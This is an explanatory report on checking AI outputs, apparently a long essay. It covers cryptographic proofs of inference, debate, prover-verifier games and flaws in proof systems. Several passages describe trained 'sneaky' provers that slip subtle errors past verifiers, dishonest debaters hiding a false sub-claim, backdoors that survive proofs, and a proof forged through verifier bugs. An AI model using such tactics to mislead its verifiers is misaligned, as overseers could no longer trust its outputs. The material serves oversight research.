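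A provider can also prove a benchmark score. It proves each answer, the grading of each answer and the final count, and outsiders learn only the score. For 1,000 questions that each fit in FlashProve's context, generating the proofs of the answers would take about 2.6 hours on one H100 and verifying them about 4.7 hours. That overhead is practical for an audit, though not for a whole service.

The questions can stay secret from the public in the same way, if someone commits to them beforehand, but the provider has to see them to run the model. The provider should therefore commit to its weights before it sees the questions, since otherwise it could train the model on them. An independent party should choose the questions, because a provider could make a secret test easy and then prove a perfect score on it.

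Proofs would also help with AI cryptanalysis, where nobody can check a claim that a model searched and found nothing. As 孙 reports, Anthropic imagines a provider proving that a particular model had spent at least a million tokens examining a software change without finding a vulnerability. Such a proof would show that the search took place, but not that it was done well. A real search also needs a far longer context than 1,024 tokens.

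Developers have their own reasons to want this technology. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, says the technology can reveal whether an insider has tampered with a deployed model. The page also says that Anthropic had publicly committed to building a prototype.

### Agreements on AI development and proofs about training

Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, lists two uses for regulators: enforcing a rule that companies serve only approved models, and confirming that certain chips are running models and not training new ones. Commitments apply directly to the first use, provided that the regulator can sample from all of the company's output. The second is much harder, because proofs for a million answers show that somebody ran the model a million times, but the company may have trained another model on other chips meanwhile. An inspector would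 also need to know how many chips the company has and how much work each could do.

Even with a full list of chips, these proofs are a poor measure of how much computation was done. Song points out that they don't show which GPU did the work. Gong and colleagues warn that a proof ties an answer to the committed weights but doesn't show that producing it took as much computation as the model's stated size implies. A company could therefore overstate how much computation its chips did.

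A regulator might prefer direct evidence about training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that a model's secret, committed weights reach a stated value of the training objective on public text. A developer could use this to show that its model predicts the text as well as claimed, but the proof covers only the finished weights, not how the developer obtained them.

Proving every step of a large training run takes much more computation. For a model with 17 billion active parameters, at 110 tokens a second, proving one forward pass over 10 trillion training tokens would keep an H100 busy for almost 2,900 years. Training also involves a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. The developer could reduce the work by committing to regular snapshots of the weights and proving only a few randomly chosen steps between them. As with answers, a sample would reveal widespread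 departures from the agreed procedure but could easily miss a single altered step.

### Secure hardware and recomputation

Some processors and AI chips can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software they loaded. The user checks the signature instead of a mathematical proof. This adds little computation and works with ordinary floating-point numbers and long contexts. noze says attestation is already used in production services, including Google's Private AI Compute.

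But the user has to trust the chip maker's secret keys, firmware and protection against side-channel attacks like those that recover AES keys. The user also has to trust whoever defines the approved software. Google's servers compare each machine with the company's "internal reference values", so outsiders still depend on Google. Anthropic has described its work on a similar approach, confidential inference, as early research. Its main aims are to protect model weights and users' data.

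Recomputation needs no special hardware. An auditor with a copy of the weights runs the same prompt and compares the results, allowing for small rounding differences. This takes about as much computation as the original run, or less, because the auditor can process the finished text all at once. However, as Song notes, the auditor needs the weights, the full prompt and the random numbers used for sampling, and users of a closed model have none of these.

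| Method | Extra cost per checked answer | What the user has to trust | Who can see the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | 70 to 95 times the GPU time | The cryptographic assumptions and the verifier program | The provider |
| Secure hardware | Small | The chip maker and whoever approves the software | The provider, or only the protected chip |
| Recomputation | About one more run or less | The auditor's honesty and security | The provider and the auditor |

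For now, secure hardware is the only one of these methods that a provider could apply to every answer of a closed model with modest overhead. A provider could also combine the methods by attesting all its answers and proving a small random sample, which would reveal large-scale cheating even if someone had extracted the chip maker's keys.

### What surrounds the weights

A commercial assistant's answers depend on more than the model's weights. The provider adds a system prompt, instructions that the user doesn't see, and may limit how long the model reasons, filter its answers or pass some requests to another model. A new system prompt can change the answers a great deal while the weights stay the same. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes a 2026 case in which Anthropic changed how its service handled some requests about developing frontier language models, without making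 the change visible to users. After a public outcry, it switched to openly passing such requests from Fable to the older Opus 4.8.

A proof about the weights would expose a secret switch to another model. It would expose hidden instructions only if the statement being proved fixes the entire input. FlashProve-Next therefore includes the system prompt, the sampling rule and other settings in the commitment, and keeps them secret. An auditor could then confirm that customers get the same hidden instructions as the evaluators did. The proof doesn't cover text written by a separate model, such as a summary of the assistant's reasoning, unless the provider commits to that model too. It also doesn't show that information the model got from a web page or tool is true.

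Even a proof that covered all of this would show only where an answer came from, so users who need to know that the answer is right would still have to check it. The proof is still valid if the committed model invents a legal case or gives dangerous instructions. It is also valid if a planted backdoor produces the answer, because the backdoor is part of the committed weights.

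## Proving that an answer is right

Some answers are easy to check even if they were hard to find. For example, anyone can check two claimed factors of a number by multiplying them. But if an AI system reports that something is impossible, there may be no short evidence to check. An interactive proof, in which the checker asks random questions, can still settle many such claims.

### Questions that expose a false claim

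A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. To prove that two graphs are isomorphic, a prover only has to show such a relabelling. Proving that they are not isomorphic seems to require ruling out every possible relabelling, and a graph with 50 points has about 3 × 10^64 of them.

In the 1980s, Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way around this. In each round, the verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs, shuffles its labels at random and sends the result to the prover, who has to say which graph it came from.

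For example, two graphs might each have four points and three lines, with the lines forming a chain, 1–2–3–4, in the first graph and all meeting at point 1 in the second. However the verifier shuffles the labels, only a copy of the second graph has a point with three lines, so the prover can always tell which graph was copied. But if a cheating prover claims that the chains 1–2–3–4 and 2–4–1–3 are not isomorphic, it has to guess the result of the coin toss, because a shuffled copy could equally have come from either chain. It guesses right half the time, so its chance of passing 20 rounds is 1/2^20, or about one in a million.

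Extra computing power does not help the cheat, because the shuffled graph contains no information about the coin toss. The verifier does nothing harder than toss coins and shuffle labels, but it must keep the result of the toss secret. Adi Shamir later built on the sum-check protocol to prove that a fast verifier can check the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory, even if solving it takes exponential time.

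Scalable oversight is the AI safety problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot check directly. Interactive proofs suit this problem because a more capable prover is no better at getting a false claim accepted.

### Models that prove each answer

A model's accuracy is an average, so it gives a user little information about any one answer. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, proposed training models to prove each answer to a fixed verifier that people have written and analysed. The verifier must be sound on every input, meaning that it accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s. The model only has to succeed on average, and is "β-self-proving" if it convinces the verifier of its answer to a randomly drawn input with probability at least β. Such a model is therefore right with probability at least β − s.

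They tested the idea on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. The proof is a pair of whole numbers called Bézout coefficients. For 12 and 18, the model should answer 6 and supply the coefficients −1 and 1. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that

12 × (−1) + 18 × 1 = 6.

Any common divisor of 12 and 18 also divides every sum of their multiples, including this one, which equals 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. If the model answered 3, it could not find coefficients that produce 3, because every such sum is a multiple of 6. If it answered 12, it could give the coefficients 1 and 0, but 12 does not divide 18. No wrong answer can pass, so s is zero.

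The team trained a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters in several ways. In transcript learning, the model imitates examples that include a valid proof. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, it writes its own proofs and learns from those that the verifier accepts. Reinforcement learning works only if the model already succeeds some of the time, so the team used transcript learning first. A third method added to the training examples intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to compute the divisor and the coefficients.

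| Training | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Learning to write proofs reduced accuracy by about one percentage point. Even the best model failed to prove 4 percent of its answers, although only 1.4 percent were wrong, so about two-thirds of the answers the verifier rejected were correct. A user can't tell from a rejection whether the answer is wrong, and can only try again or use another method. The run with verifier feedback also took more than a month on one graphics card, while runs with intermediate steps took about 75 minutes.

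Finding common divisors doesn't require a neural network. The method also needs a separately trained model for each kind of problem, and a supply of valid proofs to train it on. A conventional program can sometimes produce these proofs. Otherwise, researchers may be able to work backwards, for example by choosing prime numbers and multiplying them to create a factoring problem. Amit and colleagues warn that a model trained on such examples may learn patterns specific to how they were generated instead of a general method.

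The feedback method is used much more widely than the proofs. Amit and colleagues describe reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a common way to train large language models, as a version of this method. The checker in such training often compares the model's answer with a stored solution. This can improve the model, but a user who asks a new question has no stored solution to compare against, and so gets no proof that the answer is right.

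### Training the verifier as well

For many tasks nobody can write a verifier by hand, so some researchers train one. In a prover-verifier game, which Cem Anil and co-authors introduced in 2021, one network is trained to convince another, and both improve during training. At OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues used such a game to make solutions to school mathematics problems easier to check (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024).

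OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that rewarding a model only for correct answers made its solutions hard to follow. People with 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors as they did with less optimised solutions. OpenAI therefore trained the model, called the prover, in a game with a verifier, a model that had about a thousandth of the prover's training computation and served as a stand-in for a person. In each round, the verifier first learned to predict which solutions were correct. The prover then practised two roles. As a "helpful" prover it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and as a "sneaky" prover it earned them for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier. The sneaky solutions became training data for the next verifier.

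The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. After one round, the prover correctly found that Shawna is 9 and then wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. After three rounds, its arithmetic was right, but it multiplied 3 by 5 to get Shawna's age and concluded that her father is 75.

By the end of training, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as they could before it. But the prover had gained only about half as much accuracy as one trained only for correct answers, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this loss by letting one model solve the problem freely while a second rewrites the solution so that a verifier can follow it. The second model also has a sneaky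 version, which sees the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one.

A trained verifier lacks the soundness guarantee that the Bézout check provides. Kirchner and colleagues attacked their verifiers by training new sneaky provers with three reward rules. After the first round, verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size withstood all three attacks for 8,000 training steps. Verifiers a thousandth of its size remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until the fourth round. The researchers acknowledge that there is no simple way to test a verifier against every possible sneaky prover.

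*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) lets the verifier question the prover over several rounds instead of just reading one message. Hammond and Adam-Day proved that the ideal solution of this game is a valid interactive proof if the verifier minimises its worst-case error and anticipates the prover's best reply. Ordinary training minimises average error and may settle on a poorer solution, so the theorem does not cover the resulting networks.

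In their main experiment, GPT-4o acted as the prover and the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, which had to decide whether a Python program met a written description. Half the programs contained a planted bug, typically a change of about seven characters. The two best protocols improved accuracy by around 11 percent over a verifier trained alone. One of these used two provers that could not communicate, so the verifier could question them separately, like suspects in a crime. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) explains that, in theory, two such provers can convince a fast verifier of the result of an exponentially long computation, including one that involves guessing a solution and then checking it.

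Hammond and Adam-Day also estimated worst-case performance by running each test ten times and counting the cases the verifier got wrong every time. The two-prover protocol did best, but the test covered only the provers they had trained. They caution against treating the method as a guarantee of safety, and warn that training strong models to mislead a verifier could make those models better at manipulating people.

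### Debate with a human judge

The theorems about interactive proofs apply to problems with a precise mathematical definition, but whether a contract is fair depends on human judgement, which no formula describes. Complexity theorists treat such judgement as an "oracle", a black box that answers questions without revealing how it works. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that Shamir's theorem is false for computations that use an arbitrary oracle. Adding a second prover who argues the opposite side can restore the verifier's power.

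Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this kind of debate in 2018. Suppose one debater claims that White can force a win from a certain chess position within 40 moves. The judge cannot check every line of play, so the claimant plays White, the opponent plays Black, and the judge sees who wins. If both play perfectly, White wins within 40 moves exactly when the claim is true. The judge follows only one game, but its result depends on all the games that could have been played. The three researchers proved that with perfect debaters, a judge with limited time can decide the same large class of problems that Shamir's theorem covers, assuming the judge can correctly settle the simple question left at the end.

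Perfect debaters are unrealistic because they may need exponential time. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater needs only slightly more computation than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Suppose an answer depends on about a million steps, each small enough for a person to judge. One debater states what had been established halfway through. The other says which half contains a mistake, and they divide that half in the same way. After 20 rounds, one step is left, and a person checks it. A dishonest debater who starts from agreed facts and reaches a false conclusion must have made a wrong step, and an honest opponent who can carry out the steps will find it.

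Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a constant number of human judgements is enough, however long the computation. The simplest version assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. Another lets their answers vary randomly, provided that small shifts in those answers barely change the final result. In both, "correct" means the conclusion people would reach if they checked every step, so if they would consistently misjudge some kind of step, the theorem's guarantee applies to their mistaken conclusion.

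An honest debater may also know that a conclusion is false but be unable to find the mistake in the argument for it. A dishonest debater can exploit this, which is called the obfuscated arguments problem, by spreading an argument over a hundred plausible sub-claims, one of which is false but very hard to refute. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, the prover breaks its claim into sub-claims, and its opponent, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then has to pick a probability that is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

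If the estimator gives each of the hundred sub-claims a probability of 99 percent, its estimates already allow for one error among them, so the argument does not establish its conclusion. If the prover cannot find the flaw either, it cannot show that any of the estimates is wrong. The theorem is that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. It assumes that human judgement can settle the smallest sub-claims and that the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the sub-claims' probabilities do not change the conclusion. A long chain of reasoning that depends on every step may not be stable.

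### Returning to a single prover

Another weakness of debate, according to Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) in *How to Avoid Debate*, is that it needs two equally capable models with the right incentives, one of which is truthful. Two copies of the same model might share a blind spot or cooperate. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) raises a similar objection and instead gives the verifier control over how a single prover runs.

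Chen and colleagues show that one prover is enough if the result is robust, meaning that changing a small share of the human answers would not alter it. If a prover has to falsify more than 1 percent of the answers to change the result, a verifier that checks 460 answers at random has a less than 1 percent chance of missing all the false ones, whether there are ten thousand answers or ten million. Further proofs show that the prover asked the right questions and combined the answers correctly. Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement because people make mistakes anyway, and suggest achieving it by asking several people and taking the majority answer. That helps with careless errors but not with a misconception that most of the group shares.

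No single-prover method can work for every task. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that if the result depends on every oracle answer, the verifier has to check them all. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) proves that in the oracle setting, neither a single prover nor a debater can in general keep its supporting evidence hidden. A company that wants to prove a claim about human judgement may therefore have to disclose more than it would with a zero-knowledge proof about a known computation.

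### How debate works in practice

Experiments usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which the judge hears from only one AI adviser, which may be arguing for the wrong answer. In 2024 Zachary Kenton and co-authors found that debate worked better than consultancy but only slightly better than letting the judge decide alone.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) explains some of these mixed results. In its tests on code and logic problems, a critic challenged another model's answer, and a weaker model then judged that answer. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's points. It had no effect for two pairs of models in which the critic was no better than the judge. The judges in those pairs also checked far less for themselves after seeing a critique, and treated its objections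 as evidence rather than as claims to verify. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique gave most of the benefit with less computation.

The theorems assume that the judge checks the disputed step. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the classical theory of interactive proofs likewise treats the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly. Real judges may not, and debate helps some judges more than others. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate helped human judges, while consultancy barely changed their accuracy (51 percent before and 49 percent after). Results varied among AI judges. In one set-up, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, although that fall could be due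 to chance.

Debate also depends on the truth being easier to defend than a lie. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) offers some support, since models argued better for positions they believed. This helps the judge only when those beliefs are correct. If both debaters share a false belief, the same tendency would make the wrong side more persuasive.

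### From mathematics to behaviour

A proof needs a precise claim. "6 is the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18" is precise, but "this model is honest" has no agreed formal statement. One could define an honest model as one that never asserts what it internally represents as false, but checking this would require a test for what a neural network represents, and researchers have not agreed on one. Another definition could require correct answers to a fixed list of factual questions. That is easy to check, but a model could pass and still lie about everything else.

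Debate doesn't require a written definition of honesty, because people judge each case. The claim then becomes that people would call the model's behaviour honest if they examined it carefully enough. This may be the best standard available, but it covers only behaviour that people can break down into steps they can judge. It also applies only to the cases debated, whereas a claim about the model itself covers everything the model might do in future.

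An AI system can be useful and safe without anyone defining honesty, because many of its tasks can be specified. A program can come with a proof that it never exceeds a spending limit, and a mathematical argument can come with a proof that a computer can check. If the surrounding software acts only on outputs with valid proofs, the model's motives do not matter for the properties that those proofs cover. A dishonest model could refuse to produce a proof, but the software would reject any false proof it submitted.

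This is a strong argument for software, mathematics and other areas where people can write down what they want. But specifications are easy to get wrong. Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts a list and requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this. Requiring the output to contain exactly the same items as the input rules that out, but the program could still send a copy of the list to a stranger. The user has to think of that possibility and forbid it.

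Proving that an answer is right gets harder as the task grows. An AI agent that manages a company's payroll could prove that every payment matches a contract and that the totals add up, but people would have to judge whether it gave the directors a fair account of a pay dispute. Splitting the work into parts leaves people less to judge, but someone still has to decide whether the proved parts together achieve what the company wanted.

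## When a proof system is flawed or its assumptions fail

A cryptographic proof about an AI model is only as reliable as the software that makes and checks it. It also rests on unproved assumptions about elliptic curves, lattices, hash functions or error-correcting codes, and AI is now one of the tools for attacking them. Many proof systems use Poseidon, one of the hash functions against which Anthropic's model made small gains. A less than tenfold improvement in an attack would reduce the security of even a full-strength hash function by only about three bits. The circular dependence between AI and cryptography is a worry because, if an AI company's unreleased model found a serious break, that company would be among the first able to forge proofs about its own models.

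### Google's hidden circuit

In March 2026, Google announced a way for a future quantum computer to break secp256k1, the elliptic curve behind Bitcoin and Ethereum signatures, using fewer resources than earlier methods. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that the attack needs no more than 1,200 logical (error-corrected) qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, the operations that take up most of the running time. A machine with under half a million physical qubits could finish in roughly 20 minutes.

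Google wanted defenders to know how urgent the danger was without giving attackers the method. It therefore kept the quantum circuit (the list of operations) secret and published a zero-knowledge proof that it had one.

The proof covered a single step, the addition of two points on the curve. The attack repeats this step 28 times, and the rest of the method was already public. Google wrote a program that reads the secret circuit, simulates it on 9,024 random inputs, stops if any result is wrong, and counts the qubits and gates. A zero-knowledge virtual machine, which can prove that a program ran correctly, then proved that this program had accepted a circuit with at most 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates. A circuit that was wrong on more than 1 percent of inputs would pass all the tests with probability at most 0.99^9,024, or about 2^−130. The attack tolerates rarer errors.

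### A valid proof of a false claim

On 17 April the security firm Trail of Bits published its own proof, which Google's verifier also accepted. The proof described a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, but the circuit actually used almost six million Toffoli gates.

Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains the two bugs behind the forgery. Google's program read each instruction's code number twice, once to count the gate and once to carry it out, but never checked that the number was valid. A carefully chosen invalid number made the program carry out the gate without counting it. The program also let a gate use the same qubit as input and output, which resets the qubit to zero. Real quantum gates cannot erase information like this, and designers need many extra qubits and gates to work around that limit.

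The proof system had worked correctly. The forged proof accurately showed that Google's program had accepted the circuit, but the program did not check everything Google meant it to. Google fixed the bugs. They had made the original proof poor evidence for its claim about quantum attacks, since a team with no new circuit could have produced an equally convincing proof, but they were not evidence against the claim.

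Better evidence came on 1 June, when *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) described open circuits that need about 1.5 percent more qubits than Google's and up to 10 percent fewer Toffoli gates. Google's method had stayed secret for about two months. Craig Gidney, who found it, was not surprised. He explains in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that Google had already published the key idea, a compact way to multiply, in a paper on a different quantum algorithm.

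Gidney thinks such secrets would leak anyway, because announcing a hidden result draws rivals to the problem, confirms that a solution exists and reveals whom criminals could threaten for it. Gidney concludes, "We should just publish openly." A zero-knowledge proof of the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping secret would carry the same risks.

AI agents have since helped to further reduce the resources needed for the quantum attack. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes an open contest in which more than a hundred people and their agents improved a point-addition circuit. By 26 July the best entry needed 1,151 qubits and 1.3 million Toffoli gates. The product of these two numbers is less than half of Google's. The contest task is somewhat easier than the real attack because the circuit receives one of the two points as ordinary data. A version adapted to the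 real attack needs 1,162 qubits and 1.68 million gates, still fewer of both than Google's circuit.

Google's proof relies on another type of elliptic curve, which a quantum computer could also break. Babbush and colleagues acknowledge this "practical irony" but point out that no quantum computer today is powerful enough to forge the proof.

### Questions from a hash function

Google had no live verifier to choose the 9,024 test inputs, so it computed them by hashing the circuit. This is a form of the Fiat–Shamir transform, in which a hash replaces the verifier's random choices. In Freivalds' check of a matrix product AB = C, for example, the prover hashes A, B and C to get the random column r. Any change to C produces a new, unpredictable r, so the prover cannot fix r first and then choose a false C that passes the check.

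When a hash function replaces a live verifier, a cheat can try many times in private. If a false claim passes one time in a million, a live verifier will almost certainly catch it. With a hash function, the cheat can make a million small variations of the claim and publish the one that passes. Designers therefore aim for an error of about 2^−128. This is why Google needed 9,024 tests, when about 1,375 would have reduced the error to one in a million.

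The hash also has to cover everything the prover could change. In the earlier matrix example, the true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), r is (2, 3) and arithmetic wraps around at 101. If the hash covers only A and B, the prover learns r before choosing C. It can then replace the second row with (46, 48), and the check accepts the false product because 2 × 46 + 3 × 48 and 2 × 43 + 3 × 50 both equal 236.

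Mistakes like this are common. Rekt's *Default Settings* reports that the security firm OtterSec found them in six proof systems. To show how serious the mistakes were, OtterSec invited people to submit a valid proof that they knew positive whole numbers satisfying a³ + b³ = c³, although no such numbers exist. Developers had fixed most of the six systems by January 2026. Trail of Bits had described the same kind of mistake in 2022.

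Even when a proof system is implemented correctly, its standard security proof assumes that the hash function is completely random. A real hash function is a short public program that other programs can run. Until recently, the only protocols known to fail because of this difference were contrived ones. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, attacked a standard protocol based on GKR, the layered form of sum-check. Whatever hash function the protocol uses, a cheat can write a program that runs the function to compute which point of the program's output the verifier will test. The program then produces an output that differs from the claimed one but agrees with it at that point.

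The cheater has to design the program being proved, so a verifier can reduce the danger by insisting on a fixed program that independent reviewers have inspected. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Schneier calls the result exciting in theory but highly contrived, and does not expect it to lead to practical attacks.

### Conjectures about error-correcting codes

SNARKs that avoid elliptic curves usually combine a hash function with an error-correcting code, which spreads any change in the data over many places. A Reed–Solomon code treats the data as values of a polynomial and adds the polynomial's values at extra points. For instance, the data 3 and 5 are the values of the line 3 + 2x at 0 and 1, and the code adds the line's values at 2 and 3, which are 7 and 9. Two different lines agree in at most one place, so changing the data changes at least three of the four values.

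A cheating prover might send a list that fits no valid polynomial, so the verifier checks random positions. If the list differs from every valid one in at least a fraction δ of its positions, q checks all miss the problem with probability at most (1 − δ)^q. A test designed for a larger δ needs fewer checks, so the proof is shorter. For codes that double the length of the data, mathematicians have proved the method sound for δ up to about 0.29, where reducing the error to 2^−128 takes about 256 checks. Many designers relied instead on a conjecture that δ could be almost 0.5, which would reduce the number of checks to about 128.

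The conjecture was about a shortcut for testing many lists at once. The verifier multiplies each list by a random number, adds the results and tests only the sum. This works if one bad list almost always makes the sum bad too, a property known as a proximity gap.

In November 2025 several papers showed that the conjecture is false for some values of δ near the limit. They include *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) and *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues, 2025). *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity* (Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck, 2026) later gave a simpler counterexample.

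Kadianakis (2025) warned in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* that a system advertised as having 100 bits of security might have only 80, which would make forging a proof about a million times easier. One remedy is to return to the proven range, which zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps* estimates would roughly double the size of a proof and the time to verify it but hardly affect the time to make it. Moving instead to the nearest values of δ that nobody has refuted adds only 2 to 3 percent, but security then depends on a revised conjecture.

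AI may help settle what is safe. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, runs a contest in which people's AI agents try to prove a higher security level for one fixed set of parameters. According to the foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026), Lean checks each proof, and another program confirms that the theorem is exactly the one the contest requires.

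### Which proofs would survive a break

Groth16, the system that produced Google's final proof, uses elliptic curves to make very short proofs. Someone has to generate its public parameters from secret numbers and then destroy those numbers, a step known as a trusted setup. Babbush and colleagues warn that a single quantum computation could recover the secrets behind such setups. An ordinary computer could then use them to forge proofs repeatedly.

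Poseidon is a hash function made for proof systems. It consists of additions and multiplications in the proof's own number system, so proving it takes much less computation than proving a general-purpose hash such as SHA-256. But it is newer and less studied. The Ethereum Foundation has offered a $1 million prize for work to strengthen it, according to *Ethereum Foundation forms post-quantum security team, adds $1 million research prize*.

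The table shows whether an attacker could forge proofs after a practical break of each component.

| Type of proof | If elliptic curves break | If structured lattices break | If Poseidon breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16 | Forgeable | Safe | Safe |
| Lattice-based | Safe | Forgeable | Safe |
| Hash-based, using Poseidon | Safe | Safe | Forgeable |
| Hash-based, using SHA-256 | Safe | Safe | Safe |
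| Hash-based inside Groth16 (Google's arrangement) | Forgeable | Safe | Forgeable if the inner proof uses Poseidon |

The proof system in the SHA-256 row can still fail, since it depends on SHA-256 and on the results about codes. The table also applies only when the claim being proved does not involve the broken component. For example, if a provider used Poseidon to commit to its model's weights, a break of Poseidon would undermine even a Groth16 proof about those weights.

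Anthropic describes FlashProve as a zkSNARK, a term that can apply to any row of the table. To judge how long its proofs will stay reliable, a user needs to know which commitment scheme and hash function it uses.

### Lost secrecy and lost soundness

When a proof system loses its soundness, new proofs can no longer be trusted, because anyone with the attack can prove false claims. A proof made before the break is still good evidence if a trustworthy record shows its date. For example, someone with a quantum computer built in 2035 could forge a proof and backdate it, but could not have forged one that newspapers printed in 2026. Encryption differs in that a break also exposes old messages to anyone who recorded them.

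An AI provider has to consider both dangers. If it can find two sets of weights that match the same commitment, it can switch between them unnoticed, and its later proofs are worthless. If the masking in its proofs fails, old proofs may reveal the secret weights, and the provider cannot recall the copies of those proofs that others hold. Groth16 proofs avoid the second danger because they reveal nothing about the secret, even to an attacker with unlimited computing power. A quantum computer could forge a proof like Google's, but it could not extract the hidden circuit from the original proof.

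People with long-lived secrets need to replace an encryption scheme many years before it breaks. Users of a proof system could in principle wait until shortly before it breaks, but they may not know when that happens. Trail of Bits' forgery was indistinguishable from a proof of a real improvement. Someone who kept an attack secret could deceive verifiers for years.

### Reducing the risk

Ethereum's developers want to use proofs to check blocks of transactions without re-running them, but anyone who could forge a proof could create money from nothing. Ethereum Foundation (2025) set a target of 128 bits of security, accepted 100 bits for the first months, and ruled out wrappers with trusted setups, such as Google's. After the refutations, Kadianakis asked for 128 bits of security that is mathematically proven, not conjectured. This conflicts with the need to keep each proof under 300 KiB,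 because more security usually makes proofs larger.

*zkEVM Security Sprint* (Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis, 2026) sets the deadline for early December 2026. It also requires a security argument for each system as a whole, because components that are sound separately may be unsafe when combined.

Formal verification can remove some mistakes. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how Dalal used Claude to translate the main theorems of a new proof tool into Lean. The tool depended on 30 pages of arguments that nobody had peer-reviewed. Dalal found strong evidence that the theorems follow from their assumptions, but does not consider this a substitute for peer review. Formally verifying the verifier would not have stopped the forgery of Google's proof, because the bugs were in the program whose run the verifier was checking. For an AI model, reviewers would also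 have to check the code that defines the model, its rounding and how it chooses tokens.

Another protection is to require several proofs of the same claim. The Block's *Ethereum devs plan Layer 1 zkEVM rollout* describes a plan in which the computers that check Ethereum's blocks would verify three independent proofs. If all three must pass, a forger has to defeat every one, but this helps only if the proof systems have different weaknesses. Three systems that all use Poseidon could fail together, and three systems running Google's original program would all have accepted the impossible circuit. Extra proofs also make the secret harder to protect, because any one of them could leak it.

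Providers also need a way to replace a weak component without breaking the link to their earlier commitments. While the old scheme is still sound, a provider can commit to its weights under a new scheme, prove that both commitments are to the same weights, and publish the proof with a reliable date. If it waits until the old scheme is broken, users will have to trust its claim that the model is the same.
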